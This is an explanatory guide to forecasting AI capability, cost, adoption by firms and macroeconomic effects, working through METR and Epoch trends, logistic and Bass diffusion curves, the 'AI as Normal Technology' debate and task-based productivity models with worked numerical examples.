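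iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology site's report on OpenAI's figures, gives two estimates of its pace. Epoch AI has the best models gaining 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has them gaining 16.4 since August 2025. Extending those rates from February 2026 to the end of 2028 adds between 41 and 48 points. That range looks wonderfully narrow beside a 90-fold one, but the comparison is unfair, because the index behaves like a logarithm and the horizon doesn't. Counted in doublings, the horizon projections run from 5.4 to 11.9, which is a factor of 2.2. The index still varies less, though its two rates come from similar recent periods, whereas METR's windows reach back to very different dates.

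A weakness of the index is that nobody knows what a one-point gain means in practice. If scores rose by 45 points between 2026 and 2028, we would know that models had improved, but not whether a bank could trust one with a mortgage application. The time horizon is easier for a manager to understand because it is measured in units of time.

Capability may not keep rising at a steady rate, either. METR studied progress inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's own index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives the interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and notes that other choices of method widen it. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that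 Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which makes the finding hard for outsiders to check.

Much of the disagreement is about which models to count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that one can argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and the pace is otherwise unchanged, but he thinks that including the company's unreleased models rules this out. The public models are the better series for forecasting deployment, since a shop or a hospital can only buy what is on sale. The unreleased models are still useful as an early sign of what customers may be able to buy later.

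### Price per token and cost per task

AI companies charge mostly by the *token*, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Price per token is easy to look up, but it is a poor measure of what work costs because what a token provides changes over time. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with products such as television sets, which change much more from one decade to the next than a kilowatt-hour of electricity does. For a bank, the closest equivalent to a stable unit like the kilowatt-hour is a customer call that the system has resolved.

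The cost of a completed task depends on the price per token, the number of tokens each attempt uses, and how often an attempt succeeds. If someone has to check the work, the cost of each attempt also includes that person's time. The figures below are invented and apply to a system that keeps trying until it succeeds.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
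| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 3 million |
| Chance of success | 50% | 80% |
| AI cost per completed task | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| The same, with a $20 check of every attempt | $44.00 | $32.50 |

The price per token falls by 80%, but the AI cost of a completed task nearly doubles because the newer system reasons for much longer. The total cost still falls by about a quarter because people have fewer failed attempts to check. A forecaster who extended only the first row would expect the task to become far cheaper than it does, while one who extended only the fourth would expect customers to leave. In this example, buyers care about the total cost in the last row, which is also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

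Spending figures combine all of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the AI agents that the company's median researcher used in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, up 62% from September. This figure uses list prices for outside customers, which may differ from what the computing costs OpenAI. iXBT reports that the agents' combined working time per researcher has risen from 4 hours a day to about 46. Total spending could therefore grow quickly even while each task became cheaper, and we can't tell from the total whether that happened.

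### Limits on power, chips and money

An exponential trend in anything that uses up resources has to slow eventually. A forecaster can estimate when by dividing the limit by present use, converting that ratio into a number of doublings, and multiplying by the doubling time. If the 62% monthly rise at OpenAI continued, the median researcher's usage would reach the heaviest tenth's level of $23,000 a day in under five months, and about $780,000 a day after a year. No company would pay that for every researcher, so either the growth slows within months or the list price stops being a useful measure of cost.

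Electricity works the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that AI data centres use 2% of a country's electricity and that their use doubles every year. They would need the entire supply in about five and a half years. If they could never have more than half of it, they would reach that limit only one year earlier. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know a limit exactly to see that a fast trend can't last until 2035, but may have no reason to expect it to slow before 2028.

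Near-term limits depend on what suppliers can build in time. A new data centre needs a grid connection, chips and financing, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. Governments can also delay projects by restricting building. Orders and construction plans are better evidence about the next two years than past trends are. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power among the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, because these trends follow from hardware economics and from the decisions of investors who risk their own money. Computing power is therefore easier to project than capability, though investors can also change their minds at the same time.

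A limit on computing power would not entirely stop progress in capability, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, as the main explanation for the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But training compute may still have been growing at its old pace, and nobody has seen what happens to the capability trend when that growth stops.

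The capability data alone aren't enough to estimate where progress will level off. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens, but its time horizons have shown no sign of flattening. When only the steep part of the curve has been measured, small differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of the final level. Forecasters have to look for evidence of a slowdown elsewhere, such as cancelled data centres or a falling share of revenue spent on training. They would have reason to raise the projection if public models gained points on Epoch AI's index at twice the present rate for a full year.

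### From capability to use

Even a correct projection of these trends would leave much uncertain about how people use AI. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve vaguer instructions and work with other people. METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who, like new contractors, lack background knowledge, so an experienced employee may need far less than eight hours for an eight-hour task.

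OpenAI's records of its own research give some idea of how performance on METR's tasks differs from performance in real research. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Eight months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that extensions of METR's chart badly overestimate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. He is right about the length, but the upward trend is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, although staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

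OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. A bank would need the success rate for its own calls, which a general index can't provide. These trends also don't show whether customers will accept the system, who will pay for its mistakes, or how long the bank will take to replace its old software.

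Adoption and capability have grown at different rates so far. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Over the same period, the trend of doubling every 131 days implies that the longest tasks AI could complete half the time became about 3.6 times longer.

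## Estimating how fast AI comes into use

The share of US firms using AI rose by half a point a month between the Census readings of 18% and 22%. At that rate, it would reach 48.5% at the end of 2030 and pass 100% in 2039. Since no share can exceed 100%, forecasters usually replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which levels off as non-users run out. They then have to estimate where the curve will level off and how quickly it will get there.

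### The logistic curve

Economists have fitted such curves since 1957, when Zvi Griliches studied how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn seed. The usual choice is the *logistic curve*, whose formula appears in a review of the field by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*:

Y(t) = C ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here Y is the share that has adopted by time t, C is the ceiling, b sets the speed, and a moves the curve earlier or later. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling and symmetric around that point, so adoption takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% of the ceiling as from 50% to 90%.

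Two readings can't settle three unknowns. The forecaster therefore assumes a ceiling and works out the other two, which is easier after rearranging the formula into a straight line:

ln(Y ÷ (C − Y)) = a + bt

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to those who will adopt but haven't yet. The table below applies this to the two Census readings, using three ceilings invented for illustration. The readings are eight months apart, and the end of 2030 comes 53 months after the later one.

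| Step | Ceiling 40% | Ceiling 70% | Ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm at 18%, November 2025 | −0.201 | −1.061 | −1.453 |
| Logarithm at 22%, July 2026 | 0.201 | −0.780 | −1.199 |
| Rise per month (b) | 0.0502 | 0.0351 | 0.0318 |
| Logarithm at the end of 2030 | 2.860 | 1.080 | 0.483 |
| Share of firms at the end of 2030 | 38% | 52% | 59% |

The last step puts the logarithm back into the original formula. For the 70% ceiling, 70 ÷ (1 + e^−1.080) is about 52.2%. The three results are projections, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one ceiling to another.

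### Why early readings can't show the ceiling

On a logistic curve, the share grows at a rate of b × Y × (1 − Y ÷ C). At a share of 20%, halfway between the two readings, and with b converted to a yearly rate, growth is 0.602 × 20 × 0.50 for the lowest ceiling, 0.421 × 20 × 0.71 for the middle one and 0.381 × 20 × 0.79 for the highest, all about 6 percentage points a year. The curve with a low ceiling and a high b therefore has about the same early growth as the one with a high ceiling and a low b, and they differ only in how that growth later changes.

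The readings held back since August provide a first test of the three curves. For 4 October 2026, the curves give between 23.1% and 23.3%, while the published share was 24.6%. All three were too low by nearly the same amount, so the test doesn't help choose between the ceilings. Adoption may be faster than the curves assume, or the Bureau's new sample may account for the difference.

By the end of 2028 the curves reach 34%, 39% and 41%. The survey might then rule out the 40% ceiling, but the other two curves would still be only about two points apart, little more than the published share can fluctuate in two weeks. Small errors in the starting data also grow. A July reading of 21% instead of 22% would put the curve with the 70% ceiling at 45% at the end of 2030, and a reading of 23% would put it at 58%.

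Forecasters need evidence about the ceiling from outside the national series. Nearly 40% of information businesses already use AI, so a 40% ceiling would mean that US firms as a whole never use AI much more than that industry does now. This could happen if most firms have little work that AI can help with. A 95% ceiling would require nearly every roofing business and hair salon with employees to have used AI in the previous two weeks. The formula treats the ceiling as fixed, but it may rise as better or cheaper systems give more firms a reason to adopt AI.

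### The Bass model

The logistic curve describes the shape of adoption without explaining it. One explanation is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Some firms adopt because of an outside influence such as advertising, and others because they see that firms like them have done so. The formula is:

dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters that have already adopted, so the share of all firms is C × F. The parameter p is the yearly rate at which firms that haven't adopted do so through outside influence. The parameter q is the strength of imitation, which matters more as F grows. Starting from no adopters at all, the solution is:

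F(t) = (1 − e^−(p + q)t) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^−(p + q)t)

Suppose 100 firms will all eventually adopt, with invented values of 0.03 for p and 0.40 for q. At the start, three firms adopt per year, all through outside influence. Once 30 have adopted, the annual rate for each of the other 70 is 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.15, so 10.5 firms adopt per year, 8.4 of them through imitation. Once 80 have adopted, the rate per firm is 0.35, but only 20 firms are left, so the total falls to 7 per year.

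The balance between the two influences changes the forecast even when the ceiling and the readings stay the same. With a 70% ceiling and imitation alone, the Bass model is identical to the logistic curve and gives 52% at the end of 2030. If p is 0.03, q has to be about 0.32 to fit both readings, and the forecast is about 50%. With outside influence alone, the forecast is 42%, because new adopters no longer bring in others. Two readings aren't enough to separate p from q or to determine the ceiling.

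An S-curve can have causes other than imitation. Fink and colleagues describe models in which firms differ in size, skills and other characteristics, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. In other models, firms learn from earlier adopters, or gain less from adopting because their competitors already have. If firms are waiting for AI to become cheap enough, a forecaster should follow the cost of a completed task, but reports from earlier adopters matter more if firms are waiting to learn from others' experience.

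The basic Bass model also assumes that nobody stops using a technology after adopting it. But a firm that tries a chatbot in March and abandons it in May is no longer counted in the Census figure.

Neither model measures how much each adopter uses the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is counted. A logistic curve is therefore reasonable for the share of firms that use AI, but a forecaster should not expect it to fit the hours people spend using AI or the tokens they buy.

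### The argument for slow diffusion

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so they expect its effects to be large but to take decades. Their argument depends on distinguishing invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, each of which has its own speed. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that hold it back.

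| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether the product helps people work | The last steps to a usable product, and poor reliability |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time needed to learn, and safety |
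| Diffusion through society | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A sudden advance in methods doesn't automatically speed up the later stages. Developers also need feedback from real use to improve a product, so slow adoption delays innovation. AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours of training. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but the process took more than two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads without endangering people. Much of the knowledge an AI system would need for office work is not written down, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

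"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that diffusion will be slowest where mistakes are most harmful. An earlier paper, "Against Predictive Optimization," lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. This is good evidence that new methods take a long time to reach such decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from safety concerns, since an old method may also be cheaper or work about as well.

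Their main example of the danger is a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The model was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are part of the treatment for sepsis. It was therefore partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made, and that clue wasn't available when a hospital needed an early warning. The case is a strong argument for testing such tools carefully before adopting them. It is weaker evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt them, because hospitals put this one into use despite the fault.

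Their main historical example is electrification, which took decades to raise productivity. In an excerpt reproduced in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David attributes the delay to the slow electrification of factories, which he traces to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Owners who did switch often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work and reorganise the staff.

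### The argument for faster adoption

The main reply is that generative AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies did. Stanford HAI estimates that 53% of American adults under 65 were using it within three years, well above the shares for personal computers and the internet at the same stage. The comparison counts computers from the launch of the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Generative AI comes out ahead even though the internet had a head start, since people were already using it before 1995.

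Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Because of the price difference, the figures don't prove that people are keener on AI than they were on computers. But the low price is one cause of the fast adoption, so it gives a forecaster no reason to expect slower adoption. Most offices also already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, whereas a factory in 1900 had to replace its machinery. The objection about working hours is stronger, and it is consistent with the executives' use of AI for only 1.5 hours a week.

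In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's first 100 million users do not prove that diffusion has sped up. They say these early users were people who will try anything with enough publicity, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. The social network Threads grew at least as fast at first and then disappointed.

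The guide also notes that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model on a given day, almost a year after these models came out. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports more detailed figures from Narayanan, with the share below 1% among free users and below 7% among paying ones. Either way, people were slow to use a better tool they already had. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which could choose the reasoning model automatically. Users then didn't have to change their habits, which might have taken years.

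AI agents might do something similar inside firms. *Lab vs. Life*, a blogger's critique of the essay, suggests that AI could adapt to a job, whereas employers had to rearrange jobs around earlier technologies. An agent could read a bank's old software, write the code to connect it to a new system, and test the result. The critique adds that a few bold firms could win customers from cautious ones, much as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws, and so force the cautious firms to follow.

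Both suggestions are plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how much time they would save. OpenAI employs engineers who work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to adapt its systems to their needs. If agents could already do most of this work, the company would have less reason to send people. An agent also can't decide who in the bank is responsible when the new system refuses a legitimate payment.

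Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. According to the critique, history supports them, but their prediction of caution is partly a recommendation.

Much of this dispute has little bearing on the Census question, which counts a firm as soon as it uses AI in one function. If half of US firms used AI in 2030 but most of them had changed nothing else about how they worked, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about diffusion. Their argument is a better reason to lower forecasts of what AI will do within each firm than forecasts of how many firms will use it.

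### Choosing a comparison technology

A forecaster with few data points on AI adoption can also use the speed at which an older technology spread. One measure that looks well suited to this is the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008) estimated an average lag of 47 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, revised to 45 in the published version of 2010. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

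For a technology released in 2022, a lag of 45 years gives 2067, and a lag of 15 years gives 2037. Neither date is a sensible forecast for American firms, many of which already use AI. The lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and it is a poor guide to how long the country's firms then take to adopt it. The fall to 15 years may also be partly an illusion, because a technology invented in 2005 has not existed long enough to show a lag of 40 years.

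The lag studies are more useful for showing how much the lag varies between technologies. In the 2008 version, the standard deviation of the lag was 39 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for only 18%. Choosing the wrong technology as a comparison will therefore probably cause a larger forecasting error than choosing the wrong country.

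To forecast adoption within a country, it is better to take the speed b from an older technology's curve. The share of American adults using computers rose from 20% in 1984 to 69% in 2003. If the ceiling was 100%, the logarithm in the fitting formula rose by 2.19 over those 19 years, or 0.12 a year. For electricity in factories, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* dates the halfway point to the 1920s, and *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports that electricity supplied 80% of manufacturing power by 1930. The speed was about 0.14 a year if the halfway point was 1920, and twice that if it was 1925. The table applies each speed to the 22% of firms in July 2026, with the invented ceiling of 70%.

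| Source of the speed | Speed per year | Share of firms at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers among adults, 1984 to 2003 | 0.12 | 30% |
| Electric power in factories, halfway in 1920 | 0.14 | 32% |
| Electric power in factories, halfway in 1925 | 0.28 | 43% |
| The two Census readings | 0.42 | 52% |
| Generative AI among adults, 40% to 53% in about a year | 0.53 | 58% |

The range from 30% to 58% is wider than the range from the three ceilings. However, if AI had spread among firms at the speed of computers, the Census share would have risen from 18% to only 19% by July 2026. It rose to 22%, so AI has spread faster than computers did, at least so far. The speed at which adults took up generative AI is too high for firms, because one person can start using a free chatbot in a minute, while a firm may need a budget, a contract and somebody willing to look after it.

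A good comparison resembles the case being forecast in what it costs to start, how much reorganisation it requires, what happens when it fails and how it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's early growth with that of Facebook and Spotify. Facebook was of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Spotify at first admitted people only by invitation. The figures being compared should also measure the same thing. In the table, the figures for computers and generative AI are shares of adults, the figure for factory electricity is a share of power, and the Census figure is a share of firms. For the running example, the best comparison would be a record of how many firms adopted earlier business software that ran on computers they already had.

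### Separate curves for separate uses

Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if it covers several kinds of use at once. In an invented example, half of all work is ordinary office work and half is safety-critical. Over four successive surveys, AI does 10%, 40%, 70% and 78% of the office tasks, and 0%, 1%, 3% and 8% of the safety-critical ones. Its share of all work is therefore 5%, 20.5%, 36.5% and 43%. Because growth in that total fell from 16 points to 6.5 between the last two surveys, a forecaster looking only at the total might put the ceiling at about 45%, just as AI use in safety-critical work was starting to climb.

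Consumer use needs its own curve because one person can decide alone, usually pays nothing and can ignore a bad answer. It has reached 53% of adults, which is more than half of any possible ceiling, so a logistic curve would show growth slowing from here on. Office use depends on managers, budgets and old software, and is at an earlier stage according to the Census readings. Safety-critical use must wait for testing and often for a regulator's approval, and a serious accident could set it back.

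The same profession can use AI for both office work and safety-critical work. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. If that pace continued on a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, the share would reach about 20% by the end of 2030. But a one-point rise could easily be sampling error, and the figures predate much better systems, so they are more useful for distinguishing the two kinds of use than for projecting either.

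The running example mostly follows the adoption curve for office work. The Census survey counts a hospital that uses AI to draft letters as a user, even if none of its doctors would use it for diagnosis. Slow adoption in safety-critical work therefore does little to lower the national share of firms using AI. How high that share can go depends mainly on how many small firms find any regular use for AI.

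## Estimating the economic effects

Even if half of US firms use AI in 2030, the country may not be noticeably richer as a result. To estimate the effect on output, economists usually treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or fitting a boiler. They estimate the share of tasks AI could affect, the fraction of those tasks for which people will actually use it, and how much it will reduce the cost of each one. They then multiply the three to get a rough estimate of the productivity gain.

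Forecasters also have to ask whether AI replaces workers or assists them, mainly because the answer affects who receives the gain. A law firm could save the same amount whether AI helps a lawyer review contracts in half the time or reviews them alone. But in the first case the firm still pays a person for the work, while in the second the money goes to whoever owns the system.

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem. If contract review makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 20% cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by about 1% × 20% = 0.2%. The approximation works best for small changes. Productivity here means *total factor productivity* (TFP), or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

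### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to estimate the gain over ten years. He took tasks worth 19.9% of GDP to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of them. On those tasks, labour costs would fall by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

TFP is therefore 0.7% higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. A May 2024 version of the paper puts labour's share at 0.535, which gives 0.66%. The result is small mostly because of the first two numbers, which together mean that AI changes less than 5% of the economy.

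*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) keeps the formula and the labour share but changes the other three inputs. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Exposed share raised to 60% | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 2.1% |
| Profitable share raised to 50% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 4.6% |
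| Labour saving raised to 40% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 6.8% |

Their result is 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposed share is triple his, their profitable share is roughly double, and their labour saving is 50% larger. The formula multiplies these three numbers, so the result differs by much more than any one of them.

The case for raising the profitable share is the strongest. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu's calculation holds it constant for a decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs will fall by 22% a year, which would make AI worthwhile for about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. They are surely right that the share will rise, although the cost of a completed task can fall much more slowly than the price of computing.

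The exposed share matters most and has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel take 60% from a study of the abilities jobs require, rather than the tasks people do. That study didn't measure what the tasks contribute to GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar. Two studies of tasks put the exposed share at 18.5% and 19.9%. With 19.9% and Aghion and Bunel's other two changes, the gain would be 2.3% over ten years.

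Acemoglu estimated the labour saving by averaging the gains from two studies, 40% in professional writing tasks and 14% in customer service. Aghion and Bunel added a 56% gain among programmers and used 25% for customer service, because the gain there had grown after the first month. Their three figures average about 40%. But the formula needs the fall in cost, which is not always the same as the rise in output. Someone who takes 40% less time over a task cuts its labour cost by 40%, while someone who produces 40% more per hour cuts it by only 29%.

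Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest values they found plausible, and then the highest. They also made a separate estimate from two earlier technology booms. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, since labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. The method is also valid only if AI is comparable to electricity and computers, which is much of what a forecaster wants to find out.

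### Five inputs and two frictions

Neither calculation covers unemployment or wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to both. It divides American workers into two groups. AI directly affects the tasks of the 62% in cognitive occupations, which are management, the professions, sales and office work. It affects everyone else, from electricians to cooks, only through the rest of the economy.

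Five inputs describe AI. The first three are familiar: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks that people use it for, and the gain from each use. The fourth is the share of AI use that automates a task instead of helping a worker with it. The fifth is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated. Two more inputs, the frictions, determine how easily displaced workers find other jobs. They are the disadvantage workers face when looking outside their own group of occupations, and how fast employers in growing occupations advertise the extra jobs they need to fill.

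| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of job search outside one's group, relative to search within it | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
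| Share of extra jobs advertised each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three cases start in mid-2026, with AI affecting 14% of tasks and people using it for 10% of those. The 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. The 10% is a judgment based on the Census Bureau's figure that 18% of firms use AI, lowered because those firms use it for only some of their work. A forecast of the share of firms using AI therefore can't be used in this model without adjustment.

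The two shares then follow logistic curves to their assumed values for 2030, and the gain per task stays constant or rises linearly. "2030" means the start of that year, so these results aren't directly comparable with a forecast for the end of 2030.

In the substantial case, the first-order calculation is almost the same as Acemoglu's. The model uses natural logarithms for the gain per task, and a 57% rise in productivity is 0.45:

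0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. The exact solution, which includes a small contribution from research, is a TFP gain of 3.1%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, because firms also buy the machines that do the automated work. The capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, which adds roughly 5.5 percentage points to GDP. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. In the modest case, the TFP gain is 0.7%, which matches Acemoglu's figure, but the economy reaches it by 2030 instead of after a decade.

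### Why one cheap task does not make everything cheap

Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are *complements*, meaning that having much more of one is of limited use without more of the others. The strength of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which they set at 0.5. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, buyers then use about 5% more of it relative to the rest, and spend a smaller share of their money on it. At an elasticity of 0.5, the effect on total output has a simple form:

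Output = 1 ÷ (s₁ ÷ x₁ + s₂ ÷ x₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the initial shares of spending on two groups of tasks, and x₁ and x₂ are the factors by which the amount of each has grown. Suppose each group starts with half of spending, and AI allows ten times as much of the first while the second stays the same. Output is then 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its old level. Even if the first group grew without limit, output would at most double. Similarly, a hospital with unlimited capacity to write discharge letters can't discharge many more patients unless it has more nurses.

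In the full model, displaced workers can move into the second group and raise its output too, so the limit is less strict. Estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and a value above one would mean buyers could more easily do without the scarce tasks. Korinek and colleagues took their value of 0.5 from earlier research on automation, which had drawn it from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations.

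### Wages, unemployment and labour's share

The three sets of assumptions lead to very different economies:

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0% | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0% | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
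| Wage in all other occupations | 0% | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Readers can work out most of the fall in labour's share by hand. In the substantial case, AI does 30% × 40% = 12% of tasks and automates three-quarters of them, or 9% of all tasks. One new task appears for every four automated, so people lose a net 6.75% of their tasks. Reducing labour's initial 60% share by 6.75% gives about 56%, and two smaller effects nearly cancel each other out.

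In the extreme case, labour's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI. Capital income is 81% higher. Cognitive workers lose heavily because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less, while workers in other occupations gain because their labour has become scarce. Transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would make up their loss, but no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

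The results for wages are less certain than those for output because they depend on how quickly the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured for AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when the cost of renting it rises by 1%. If they supplied only 1% more, the average wage in the extreme case would end 9.2% below its path without AI. If they supplied any amount at the old price, it would end 30.1% above that path. GDP would rise by at least 21% under either assumption.

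Unemployment depends just as much on how fast pay adjusts. The main results assume that half of the gap between the cognitive wage and the wage that would keep everyone in work closes each year. If pay were fully flexible, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme case would be only 2.6%, but their wage would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, their wage would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but their unemployment would be 24%. Someone who forecasts mass unemployment from AI is therefore also forecasting that employers will lay people off instead of cutting their pay.

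### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three cases and think that none can yet be ruled out. They chose the cases, so the substantial case's position in the middle is no evidence that it is the most likely. National data can't yet be used to tell which case is most likely either, because AI's fairly small effects on the labour market so far are consistent with the early years of all three. Nearly all of the difference between the cases appears after 2027.

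The team surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to compare the cases with what people expect. It asked them when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

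The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do, with about half of that use automated. That respondent also expected finding a new job to take about eight months, compared with three in normal times. Korinek and colleagues ran each respondent's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, both very close to the substantial case.

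That agreement is weaker support for the substantial case than it looks. The median results come only from the 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, who answered all five questions. The team also kept the remaining inputs, including the rate at which new tasks appear, at their values in the substantial case. Answers from the middle half of respondents implied GDP gains of 3% to 19%, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it. The survey is good evidence of how widely opinions differ, but using the median as a forecast would be a mistake because most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast firms adopt software or how pay responds.

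### The model's limits and its publisher

Korinek and colleagues leave out some forces that could change the results in either direction. Their model has no politics, business cycles, financial crises or catastrophic risks. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. It doesn't allow for layoffs reducing spending and so causing more layoffs, and it doesn't count AI's benefits to people at home. Displaced workers who find a job in another occupation immediately earn the same as everyone else there, but in reality people who change occupation often take a large pay cut.

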